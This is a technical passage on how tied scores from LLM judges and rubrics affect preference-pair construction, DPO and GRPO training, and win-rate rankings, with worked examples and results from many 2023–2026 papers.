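When two models answer the same prompts, agreement on their average scores tests the comparison more directly than global correlation does, though Landesberg suggests that global correlation is often appropriate for comparing models. Prompt difficulty affects both averages equally, so it can't help separate the models, but a judge could have a high global correlation simply because it gives lower scores on hard prompts.

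Global correlation is the right choice when answers to different prompts compete. Suppose a company wants staff to check the worst 500 of the 10,000 replies its chatbot sends each day. Each prompt has only one reply, so there is nothing to select within a prompt. A judge that gives low scores to replies on questions the chatbot handles badly is useful, even if it would tie any two replies to the same question. Ties matter here only near the cut-off, for instance if 2,000 replies share the score that decides which ones are checked.

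Gondara and colleagues' method of choosing training data keeps the highest-scored answer to each prompt, then keeps the highest-scored 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers across all prompts. The within-prompt statistics test the first step, and global correlation is closer to testing the second.

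## How do ties shape preference and fine-tuning data?

A bad tie-break in training data can influence many later replies because the model learns from the resulting example, whereas in best-of-n selection it affects only one reply. The harm in training depends on how the developer turns scores into examples.

### Five recipes for one prompt

Suppose a judge rates the four blue-sky answers 5, 5, 4 and 3, so A and B tie at the top. The table shows which preference pairs five common recipes can produce, with the chosen answer on the left of each pair.

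| Recipe | Possible pairs | What the pairs teach |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | A > D or B > D | Don't ramble |
| Highest against a random other | A or B > any other answer | Avoid jargon or rambling, but one time in three, add or drop the comparison at random |
| All pairs, ties discarded | A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D, C > D | Avoid jargon and rambling |
| All pairs with a margin of at least 2 | A > D, B > D | Don't ramble |
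| All pairs, shorter answer wins ties | The five untied pairs and B > A | Avoid jargon and rambling, and leave out the comparison |

If k of n answers share the highest score, pairing one of them with a random other answer produces a tied pair with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1). This probability is 1/3 here and would be 2/3 if three answers tied. Pairing the highest with the lowest produces a tied pair only if all n answers tie.

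Discarding ties can remove a pair with a larger quality gap and keep one with a smaller gap. Suppose response A is better than B by 0.20, and C is better than D by only 0.01. If the judge ties A with B but separates C from D, discarding ties removes A and B, the more useful pair, and keeps C and D.

### How developers have built their pairs

Many open models were trained on UltraFeedback, the dataset that Gondara and colleagues also used. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The average of these four scores can take 17 values, so it can separate answers that a single 1–5 rating would tie. GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score in a separate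 call.

Ties remained common in UltraFeedback, where Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, counted identical quality scores in 17.0% of pairs. They also found equal scores in 12.1% of pairs in a "binarised" version, which was built for the 2023 chat model Zephyr and keeps one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. In one of these pairs, both answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. The one labelled as chosen also states "Confidence: 95%". A model trained on this pair learns to favour that answer, even though the scores give no reason to prefer it.

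*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the UltraFeedback recipe as pairing the highest-scored of four answers with a random one of the other three. It lists Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 among the models trained on data from this general approach, in which a judge scores answers from several models and the developer selects a pair. Tülu 3's developers drew the rejected answer only from answers with a lower average score than the chosen one, which rules out tied pairs.

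In two 2024 papers, a model judged its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest and discarded the pair if their scores were equal. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treated scores near the top as tied and chose the shortest of those answers, to stop answers from growing longer with each round of training.

Other developers avoided close pairs. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) quote that year's reports on Llama 3 and Qwen2. Llama 3's developers kept pairs whose chosen answer was labelled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. Qwen2's developers used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred of several answers.

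Some newer pipelines build preference pairs without a judge's scores. Melikidze and colleagues report that Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, used pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen answer and a small model from the same family wrote the rejected one. In one version, the large model has 32 billion parameters and the small one has 0.6 billion. The two answers can still be equally good, even though there are no scores to tie. If both models correctly name the capital of France, for example, training on the pair teaches a preference for the large model's style.

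In Melikidze and colleagues' own system, 30 models answer each prompt. The system predicts the quality of every answer and picks two that are far apart in predicted quality, and a judge compares only those two. They report that the resulting data matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the annotations. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes over 200,000 preference pairs. For some of the pairs, a frontier model criticised the trained model's answer and provided the preferred one.

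### What a tied pair does during training

Most of these pipelines feed their pairs to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO calculates the margin

d = β [log(π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π₀(y_l))],

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

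Training on a pair pushes d upwards with a strength proportional to σ(−d), which is 0.5 at the start, when d = 0, and shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero. DPO therefore cannot represent two answers as equally good. Given a tied pair, it keeps making one answer more likely relative to the other.

The rule that labels the tied pairs determines whether these pushes cancel out. Suppose that in many tied pairs only one answer includes a comparison, and a coin flip labels each pair. If the model has a margin of d in favour of comparisons, half of the pairs push it up with strength σ(−d) and half push it down with strength σ(d). The net push is towards d = 0, so on average the model learns that comparisons don't matter. If the rule always picks the shorter answer, and that is the one without the comparison, every pair pushes the same way and the model learns to leave comparisons out.

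Even random labels cause problems. Each pair keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise arbitrary preferences. And if the judge tied answers that differ in quality, as it did with A and B, random labels train the model to ignore that difference.

### What discarding ties removes

Discarding ties avoids these arbitrary labels but changes which prompts the model learns from. Suppose a developer has one pair of answers for each of 1,000 hard mathematics prompts and 1,000 requests for explanations. The judge scores the answers equally in 20% of the mathematics pairs, where one answer is often wrong, and in 80% of the explanation pairs, where both are usually decent. Discarding the ties leaves 800 mathematics pairs and 200 explanation pairs, so explanations fall from half of the data to a fifth.

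A minimum margin strengthens this effect because it also removes pairs that the judge separated only slightly. The remaining pairs mostly contrast good answers with clearly bad ones, so they show little about what separates an excellent answer from a good one. The effect can also grow as the model improves. In the earlier example of a rubric with five criteria, discarding ties would leave 68% of random pairs at first and 36% once the answers had improved.

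Many of the discarded pairs probably contain real differences. Landesberg's judge tied about four times as many pairs as the reference labels did, so at most about a quarter of its ties could also be ties in the reference. Girrbach and colleagues tested pairs from Tülu 3's preference data. A developer who rescored that data from 1 to 5 with one of their judges and dropped the ties would lose 43% to 69% of it.

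However, the judge's scores don't show which answer in a tied pair is better. An arbitrary label doesn't add that information, so with only those scores, discarding the pair may still be the best option.

### The case for treating ties as noise

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO data. In their translation experiments, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The highest-scored and lowest-scored translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. In the tied pair, the translation with the higher score counted as chosen. For summaries, they used existing pairs and treated a pair as tied if a DPO-trained model barely separated its two summaries.

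On two translation tasks and one summarisation task, the best models came from training on the clear pairs alone. Adding ties to the same pairs made DPO worse. It also kept the trained model closer to the original, as expected from the analysis of random labels.

This is good evidence for dropping pairs that are almost exactly equal, but weaker evidence for dropping a coarse judge's ties. The closest two of 32 translations differ very little, whereas two answers that both get a 4 out of 5 can differ a lot.

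In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the judge-scored UltraFeedback dataset into three groups by margin, the score difference within each pair, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the margins shrank. One possible reason is that training on two similar answers can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. Another is that pairs with large margins may have better chosen answers, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the margin.

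The best margin may also differ between models. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises filters based on external scores for treating quality as a property of the data alone. How much a pair helps also depends on the model being trained and the training objective, so a pair that doesn't help a weak model might still help a strong one.

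### Training on ties as ties

A developer can also keep the tied pairs and tell the model that they are ties. Chen and colleagues replaced the win-or-lose model inside DPO with two older statistical models that allow a third outcome. In the version based on Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, an answer wins only if it is better by more than a threshold α:

P(y_w wins) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

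Chen and colleagues set α = ln 3, so two equal answers tie half the time. Training on a tied pair now moves d towards zero, and has no effect if d is already zero.

With this change, adding ties no longer hurt performance. Both tie-aware versions translated and summarized about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs, and the ties helped keep them closer to the original model.

Training on tied pairs did help the model recognise new ties. At β = 0.1, Chen and colleagues used the trained models' margins to classify translation pairs as a win or a tie. Ordinary DPO, trained on clear pairs, correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both kinds, correctly classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the tied ones. On tied pairs, ordinary DPO's margins had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version.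 A margin of 13 means near-certainty that one answer is better. Discarding ties can thus leave a model with strong preferences between nearly equal answers, which matters if a developer later uses its margins to score answers.

TODO, the method of Guo, Yin and colleagues, applies the same threshold idea to chat data. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, and on Chatbot Arena, where human voters called 29.4% of comparisons ties. The table shows how often the trained model ordered held-out pairs correctly, and its MT-Bench score out of 10.

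| Training data | DPO accuracy | TODO accuracy | DPO MT-Bench | TODO MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% | 5.94 | 5.85 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% | 5.50 | 5.52 |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% | 5.71 | 5.83 |

TODO did better than DPO whenever the data included ties, but on UltraFeedback, ties lowered the accuracy of both methods. Each training set there had 20,000 pairs, so every tied pair replaced a clear one and apparently gave the model less information about how to order answers. Ties from human voters raised TODO's accuracy by 1.7 points, perhaps because a person who calls a tie has actually compared the two answers. The differences are small given the standard error of about 1.1 points for accuracy on UltraFeedback's 1,500 test pairs. The test also included no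 tied pairs, so it didn't measure whether a model could recognise them.

On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral trained with DPO averaged 66.2 without ties, 70.8 with 20% ties and 65.6 with 30%. Llama 3's average stayed between 70.4 and 70.8 at every share of ties. Mistral's swings look more like unstable training than an effect of ties.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes a similar change to the training of reward models and also reports benefits.

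### Comparing groups or imitating one answer

A developer with many answers per prompt can group the tied ones. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, introduced GraphDPO, which compares each answer only with answers in lower-scoring groups, so training does not directly prefer one tied answer to another. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with eight answers per prompt. Automatic checks, rather than a judge, scored mathematics answers as correct or incorrect and programming answers by the share of tests passed.

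| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one best and one worst answer | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO, all eight in a strict order | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| GraphDPO, ties grouped | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

PRO must rank even equally correct answers, so its lower scores are consistent with the view that arbitrary orderings do harm. But GraphDPO also differs from PRO in how it compares each answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of handling ties. The result may not carry over to lenient judges, because their top group can mix excellent answers with poor ones.

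Pang and colleagues found another use for tied pairs. Their method, MixDPO, calls a pair "difficult" if its scores differ by less than 0.5 by default. Unequal scores differ by at least 0.5, so the 7,387 difficult pairs must be exact ties. They make up 12.1% of the roughly 61,000 pairs, the same share that Guo, Yin and colleagues found. MixDPO first applies DPO to the other pairs, from the largest margin to the smallest. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen answers in the difficult pairs and ignores the rejected ones.

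The arbitrary label matters less when a model is trained to imitate the chosen answer. In the binarised data, the chosen answer is the highest-scored one, so if the rejected answer ties with it, either is a reasonable example to copy.

With Llama-3-8B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 16.8% under DPO and 36.7% under MixDPO. The length-controlled rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 9.4% to 14.4%. Much of this gain may come from the ordering of the pairs. Pang and colleagues report that imitating the tied answers instead of discarding them improved the length-controlled rate but had little effect on the raw one.

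The gains also didn't extend to every test. On Arena-Hard, the same model's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, or from 31.2% to 26.3% with ties counted as half a win. With Mistral-7B, MixDPO matched or beat DPO on every measure.

Extending imitation to pairs with small but real margins removed most of the benefit. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, the number of difficult pairs grew to 18,653 and the length-controlled win rate fell to 6.5%, below DPO's. At 1.5, with 30,653 difficult pairs, it fell to 3.8%. DPO therefore seems able to use information in small score differences that imitation discards, which is a reason not to treat near-ties as ties.

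### Sixty-six models from one pool

In their five-format study, Gondara and colleagues also tested how ties affect trained models. They used DeepSeek's scores to pick one answer per prompt, breaking ties at random, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the top 10%, 25% or 50% of these picks. For comparison, they trained on random answers, on the longest answers and on the full pool. They ran each condition three times, which produced 66 models.

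Each model answered 300 new prompts. Four judges compared each answer, in both orders, with the one that GPT-4 had rated highest for that prompt in the original collection. A model got 1 point if its answer won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 otherwise. The table shows how much selecting with each format improved the win rate over random selection when Gondara and colleagues kept 50% of the answers.

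| Format used for selection | Gain over random, in points | Judges with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.6–8.6 | 3 of 4 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5.4–11.0 | 4 of 4 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 3.8–9.1 | 4 of 4 |
| Comparison with a fixed answer | 4.9–9.3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tournament | 4.7–6.4 | 3 of 4 |

Adjusting for answer length and formatting hardly changed these gains. Even accept-or-reject verdicts helped, although they left several answers tied for first on more than three quarters of prompts. Apparently, removing the rejected answers improved the data even when the choice among the rest was random. The advantage was less certain with smaller selections. At 25%, only the 1–5 and 0–100 scores beat random selection under three judges, and at 10% no format did.

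The formats selected very different answers. The overlap between two formats' selections (shared answers divided by all answers that either selected) averaged 0.02 at 10%, 0.06 at 25% and 0.15 at 50%. At 10%, two sets of 400 answers had only about 16 in common. Two independent random selections, each with one answer per prompt, would share about 10.

Ties probably explain part of this. DeepSeek accepted about half of the answers, and no prompt had more than four, so at least 1,800 prompts had an accepted answer. These all had the same score and competed for 400 places. If Gondara and colleagues had repeated the random draw with the same accept-or-reject verdicts, the two selections would have shared at most about 88 of their 400 answers. The formats may therefore disagree about quality less than their low overlap suggests.

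No format beat another under more than one of the four judges. But the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 3 to 5 points. Its 95% confidence intervals rule out differences larger than 6.4 to 11.3 points, depending on the judge. The gains over random selection were between 2.6 and 11.0 points, so a poor choice of format could halve the gain without the study detecting it.

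The direction of the results weakly suggests such a disadvantage. Accept-or-reject did worse than the 1–5 ratings in all 12 combinations of judge and selection size, and worse than the 0–100 scores in 11 of 12. These comparisons aren't independent, because the four judges assessed the same models on the same prompts. The clearest gap was 5.2 points, between accept-or-reject and the 1–5 ratings at 50%. It was significant only in the assessments by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which comes from the same family as the judge that selected the data.

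The training may also have been too insensitive to reveal differences between formats, since models trained on 400 random answers came within 2 points of those trained on all 15,406. Gondara and colleagues didn't train a model on the answers with the highest reference scores, so it is unclear how much a perfect choice among tied answers would have helped. They also fine-tuned only on selected answers, without rejected ones, so their results don't show how the choice of format affects DPO.

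## What happens when a rubric gives a whole group the same reward?

Developers usually build preference pairs before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the judge scores new answers throughout training, so ties can become more common as the model improves. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the sum of the group's standard deviation σ and a tiny constant ε.

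If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether they all scored 10 out of 10 or all scored 2. Without ε, the formula would divide zero by zero, and standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. This problem is usually called advantage collapse, as in the title of *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). GRPO often also penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and that penalty still applies to these groups.

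Suppose a rubric has a single yes-or-no criterion, and each of eight answers passes it independently with probability p. All eight pass with probability p⁸, which is 17% at p = 0.8 and 66% at p = 0.95. At the higher pass rate, the model learns nothing from two thirds of the groups, although one in twenty of its answers still fails. The same happens at p = 0.05, where all eight answers fail 66% of the time.

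### Full and partial ties

A group can contain many ties without being uniform. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, where 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. The six tied answers each get an advantage of 0.47, the next gets −0.28 and the last gets −2.56. Training on this group mainly steers the model away from the worst answer. If one of the six tied answers is much better than the other five, the model doesn't learn to prefer it.

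A single criterion can also have no effect even when the totals differ. In the blue-sky example, all four answers get 5 points for mentioning the scattering of blue light. Those points raise the average by 5, so they cancel out of every advantage. Changing the criterion's weight doesn't help, as *RuACT* (2026) points out, because every answer still gets the same number of points.

### Saturation at the top, failure at the bottom

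*RuACT* calls a criterion saturated if every sampled answer passes it and unreachable if every one fails it. When Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions with eight sampled answers per question, 36% of the criteria were saturated and 25% were unreachable, so 61% had no effect on the advantages.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that all answers in a group received the same verdict on 52% to 81% of criteria across four datasets and three models. Tied totals were much rarer, because a single criterion on which two answers differ can separate them. In groups of eight, 5.8% of pairs had the same point total on a medical dataset and 20.6% on a science dataset.

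Unreachable and saturated criteria need different remedies. In *RuACT*'s tests, sampling 64 more answers produced a pass on only 21% of the unreachable criteria, but stating the criterion in the prompt raised the pass rate from 1% to 91%. The model could meet these criteria but rarely did unless they were stated, so *RuACT* trains it to act as if it had seen them. The model already meets saturated criteria, so there the rubric needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

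Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often all the answers in a group tie. They trained Qwen3-8B both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B judged the answers. When training alternated between the two tasks on a fixed schedule, 27% to 32% of groups tied up to step 800, and 44% tied at step 1,000. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points. Under their method, RACE, which switches tasks when rewards saturate, 24.5% of 32,653 groups tied, with no upward trend. The two methods were measured on different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

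Under RACE, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of the uniform groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. High scores were common overall, but these figures imply that about 31% of the high-scoring groups were uniform, compared with less than 5% of the others. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found a similar concentration near the maximum reward in agents that operate phone apps.

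Chen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the answers had come to satisfy every criterion. But a judge that misses flaws would produce the same pattern. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that credit vague statements, so an answer that omits a required action ties with one that includes it.

### Adding zeros to a saturated group

Adding imaginary rewards to a group of equally rewarded correct answers can make their advantages nonzero, but it doesn't distinguish one correct answer from another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. An automatic check of the final answer supplied the reward. In one experiment, they added imaginary rewards of zero when calculating the mean and standard deviation. With eight correct answers and two zeros, the mean is 0.8 and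 the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.

The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Correct solutions given a wrong final answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong solutions written by the model | 31.5 | 41.2 |

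On the larger model, all five versions of zero-padding did worse than plain GRPO, though padding helped the smaller model. Replacing the final answer of a correct solution hurt both models, probably because it penalises sound reasoning. Both models improved when they wrote some deliberately wrong solutions for each group, which made the solutions differ in reasoning as well as in reward.

Plain GRPO also improved the larger model by 3 points, even though the problems were supposedly saturated. This is probably because a model can solve a problem eight times in a row and still sometimes fail it. A problem it solves 95% of the time has a 66% chance of passing the filter, and about a third of its later groups will contain at least one wrong answer.

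### Scoring how the agent searched

When the main reward is the same for a whole group of attempts, a rubric can help tell them apart. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching the web. The main reward measured how closely the words of the final answer matched the correct one, and it was the same for the whole group 41% to 48% of the time. They had a language model compare the searches in pairs under two criteria, one of which was whether the agent stopped once it had enough evidence, and added the results to the reward.

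| Model | Uniform groups before | Uniform groups after | Share made usable | Of all-wrong groups | Of all-correct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 32% | 59% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 43% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 32% | 54% | 21% |

"Usable" here means only that the rewards now differ. The criteria came from comparing successful searches with failed ones, which may be why they produced different rewards in fewer of the all-correct groups.

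The trained agents were 2.0 to 4.2 points more accurate than with plain GRPO. Simply discarding the uniform groups changed accuracy by −1.7 to +0.5 points. The type of rubric also mattered. With a fixed rubric for each question, the 14B model did 4.1 points worse than with plain GRPO.

### Different verdicts with the same total

Some ties arise because answers pass different criteria but get the same number of points. Yazdani and colleagues replace the point total with an estimate from item response theory, a statistical approach to scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. An answer of quality z passes criterion j with probability

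P = Φ(a_j(z − b_j)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of z given the answer's verdicts, assuming that quality is normally distributed around zero.

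Suppose two criteria are worth one point each and have a = 1, with difficulties of 0 and 2. An answer that passes only the easier criterion gets 1 point, and so does an answer that passes only the harder one. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the first answer's estimated quality is about 0.43 and the second's is about 0.62.

In groups of eight, this method reduced tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical dataset, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science dataset. It can't separate answers with identical verdicts, so it can't help when every answer passes every criterion. Identical verdicts probably account for most of the remaining ties.

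Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than it did when trained with plain GRPO. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run, so the benefit may not carry over to other models.

### Separating excellent answers from good ones

If all the answers pass every criterion, separating them requires new criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that reward errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers, because those are the answers training moves the model towards. A tie between two terrible answers does little harm if training discourages both, but a tie between a good answer and an excellent one means that training doesn't favour the excellent one. The paper therefore has a language model write rubrics using high-quality answers that the model being trained did not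 produce.

*RuACT* splits saturated criteria into finer ones during training. In the blue-sky example, "mentions the scattering of blue light" might lead to "says that sunlight contains many colours". A language model proposes the finer criteria without seeing the answers, and the system keeps up to three that some answers pass and others fail. The new criteria share the original's weight, so the topic doesn't count for more than before. Of the proposed criteria, 64% still got the same verdict for all eight answers.

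*RuACT* checked whether the new differences reflected quality by comparing the rewards with an independent judge's assessments of 2,400 new answers. It measured agreement as tie-aware accuracy, excluding pairs that the judge tied.

| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With finer criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled finer criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

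Shuffling the finer criteria so that they no longer matched the original ones broke the most ties but lowered agreement, while the matching criteria broke almost as many ties and raised it. By a rough calculation, the rewards correctly ordered about 62% of the pairs they separated both before and after the split, compared with 54% for the shuffled criteria.

Splitting criteria had a small effect on the trained Qwen3-4B, raising its average on four benchmarks from 56.5 to 57.3. A simpler method that gave more weight to criteria on which the answers differed did at least as well. Combining the split with training on unreachable criteria raised the average to 59.1. On the two medical benchmarks, discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling others achieved most of the full method's gain.

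*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) also adjusts the weights during training. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is the share of the maximum score that the group gets on that criterion, counting high-reward answers more heavily. A criterion at 50% gets 25 times the multiplier of one at 90%. This improved average benchmark scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights, but it can't create a difference where all the answers have the same score.

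Chen, Jiang and colleagues instead retrain how the model writes rubrics. When a group's answers differ but their rewards are nearly the same, RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scored answers and rewards new rubrics that separate them in the same order. If the scores are exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, so the model learns to write rubrics that favour an arbitrarily chosen answer. Near-ties made up only about 5% of the cases in their analysis, which limits the damage.

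RACE's trained model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule. Training with a reward model that outputs decimals, and so should rarely tie, gave an average of only 63.5, even though that reward model scored 86% on RewardBench 2 and RACE's rubrics scored 49%. Neither rare ties nor high accuracy on a fixed benchmark guarantees a good training reward.

### When finer rewards amplify mistakes

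Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. If seven answers score 1 and one scores 0, the lowest gets an advantage of −2.65. It gets about the same advantage if the other seven score 0.80 and it scores 0.79. A judge's mistake in an otherwise tied group can therefore have as much influence as a real failure.

Even a reliable judge makes enough mistakes for this to matter. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 give each verdict three times, an average of 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus. Suppose eight answers all deserve to pass ten criteria, and each verdict is independently wrong 1.27% of the time. At least one of the 80 verdicts would then be wrong in 64% of groups. The real figure is probably lower, because mistakes are more likely on borderline cases than on clear passes.

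*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often such noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. In a group of eight with independent, normally distributed errors as large as the real spread in quality, an answer one standard deviation above average gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time. If the errors are three times as large as the spread, this falls to 64%. Finer criteria are therefore riskier when the answers are nearly equal in quality.

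One remedy is to subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so that small differences in reward produce small advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

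## How should ties count in win rates and rankings?

A model's win rate against a baseline depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Two models can swap places in a ranking when the rule for counting ties changes.

### Four win rates from the same verdicts

Suppose an evaluator compares models X and Y each against the same baseline on 100 prompts. X gets 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties. Y gets 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties.

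| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as half a win | 55% | 55% | Neither |
| Ties are left out | 60% | 56% | X |
| A tie counts as a failure | 30% | 45% | Y |
| Wins and ties count together | 80% | 65% | X |

Half credit for ties gives a win rate of 50% plus half the difference between the shares of wins and losses. Both models won 10 more comparisons than they lost, so both get 55%. Leaving out ties favours X because its 10 extra wins come from only 50 decided comparisons, while Y's come from 80.

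If the results are independent, an evaluator could report a statistically significant lead for either model by choosing how to count ties. X's lead without ties is less than half its standard error, but the 15-point gaps in the last two rows are more than twice theirs and arise only because Y ties less often.

The best rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting each tie as half a win estimates how often the model would win if a coin flip settled the ties. A company that must pay to switch models may want to count only wins, because a tie doesn't justify the cost. A company looking for a cheaper replacement can count ties as wins, because an equally good answer is enough. Publishing the number of wins, ties and losses lets readers apply whichever rule they need.

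Evaluators treat ties differently. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for both models. The leaderboard on the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems' *Model Rankings* leaves ties out.

A coarser judge changes most of these numbers even if the models stay the same. Suppose it turns half of Y's wins and half of its losses into ties at random. Y's win rate falls from 55% to 52.5% if ties count as half a win, and from 45% to 22.5% if only wins count, but stays at 56% if ties are left out. In practice, a coarse judge is more likely to tie answers that are close in quality. Leaving out ties then keeps only the clearest pairs, which can exaggerate the stronger model's lead.

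### How order-swapping creates ties

Evaluators can have a judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order, and count a tie if the two verdicts disagree, as Zheng and colleagues did. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties. Neither model gains from the position bias, but these ties don't mean that the answers are equally good.

Suppose the judge gives consistent verdicts on a share r of the pairs, and a model wins a share q of those. With half credit for the rest,

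win rate = 50% + r(q − 50%).

If a model wins 70% of the pairs the judge decides and ties count as half a win, its win rate is 66% when the judge decides 80% of the pairs, 60% when it decides half, and 54% when it decides 20%. Leaving out the ties gives 70% each time, but this describes the whole test set only if the undecided pairs resemble the decided ones.

Differences between models shrink in the same way. If the judge decides half of the pairs, a 10-point lead on those pairs becomes a 5-point lead overall. Random noise also shrinks, but more slowly, so a lead takes more prompts to detect. When two models are close to even, a judge that decides a quarter of the pairs needs about four times as many prompts as one that decides all of them.

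Showing each pair once in a random order still pulls win rates towards 50%. If the judge picks the first answer on half of the pairs regardless of content, each model wins about half of those by chance. The expected win rate is the same as with swapping and half credit, but the evaluator can't see which verdicts depended on the order.

The five-format study shows why win rates from different judges aren't comparable. Gondara and colleagues tested their trained models with four judges, which decided different shares of the pairs, and every undecided pair counted as 0.5. They therefore compared models only when the win rates came from the same judge.

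Of the four judges, Olmo-3-7B gave the smallest gain over random selection in all five formats when 50% of the selected answers were kept for training. With the 1–5 ratings, for example, the gain was 5.4 points with Olmo and 8.7 to 11.0 with the other three. Olmo may have decided fewer pairs or been worse at recognising the better answer. We can't tell which, because the study doesn't report the share of pairs each judge decided.

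Half credit also makes such gains ambiguous. A gain of 9 points could come from winning on about nine more prompts in 100, as Gondara and colleagues describe it, or from turning 18 losses into ties.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from three models in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. With GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of prompts, and averaging the two orders often gave a preference near 0.5. GPT-4's averaged preferences usually still favoured one answer. Allowing the judges to declare ties made position bias worse.

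### What the main benchmarks do

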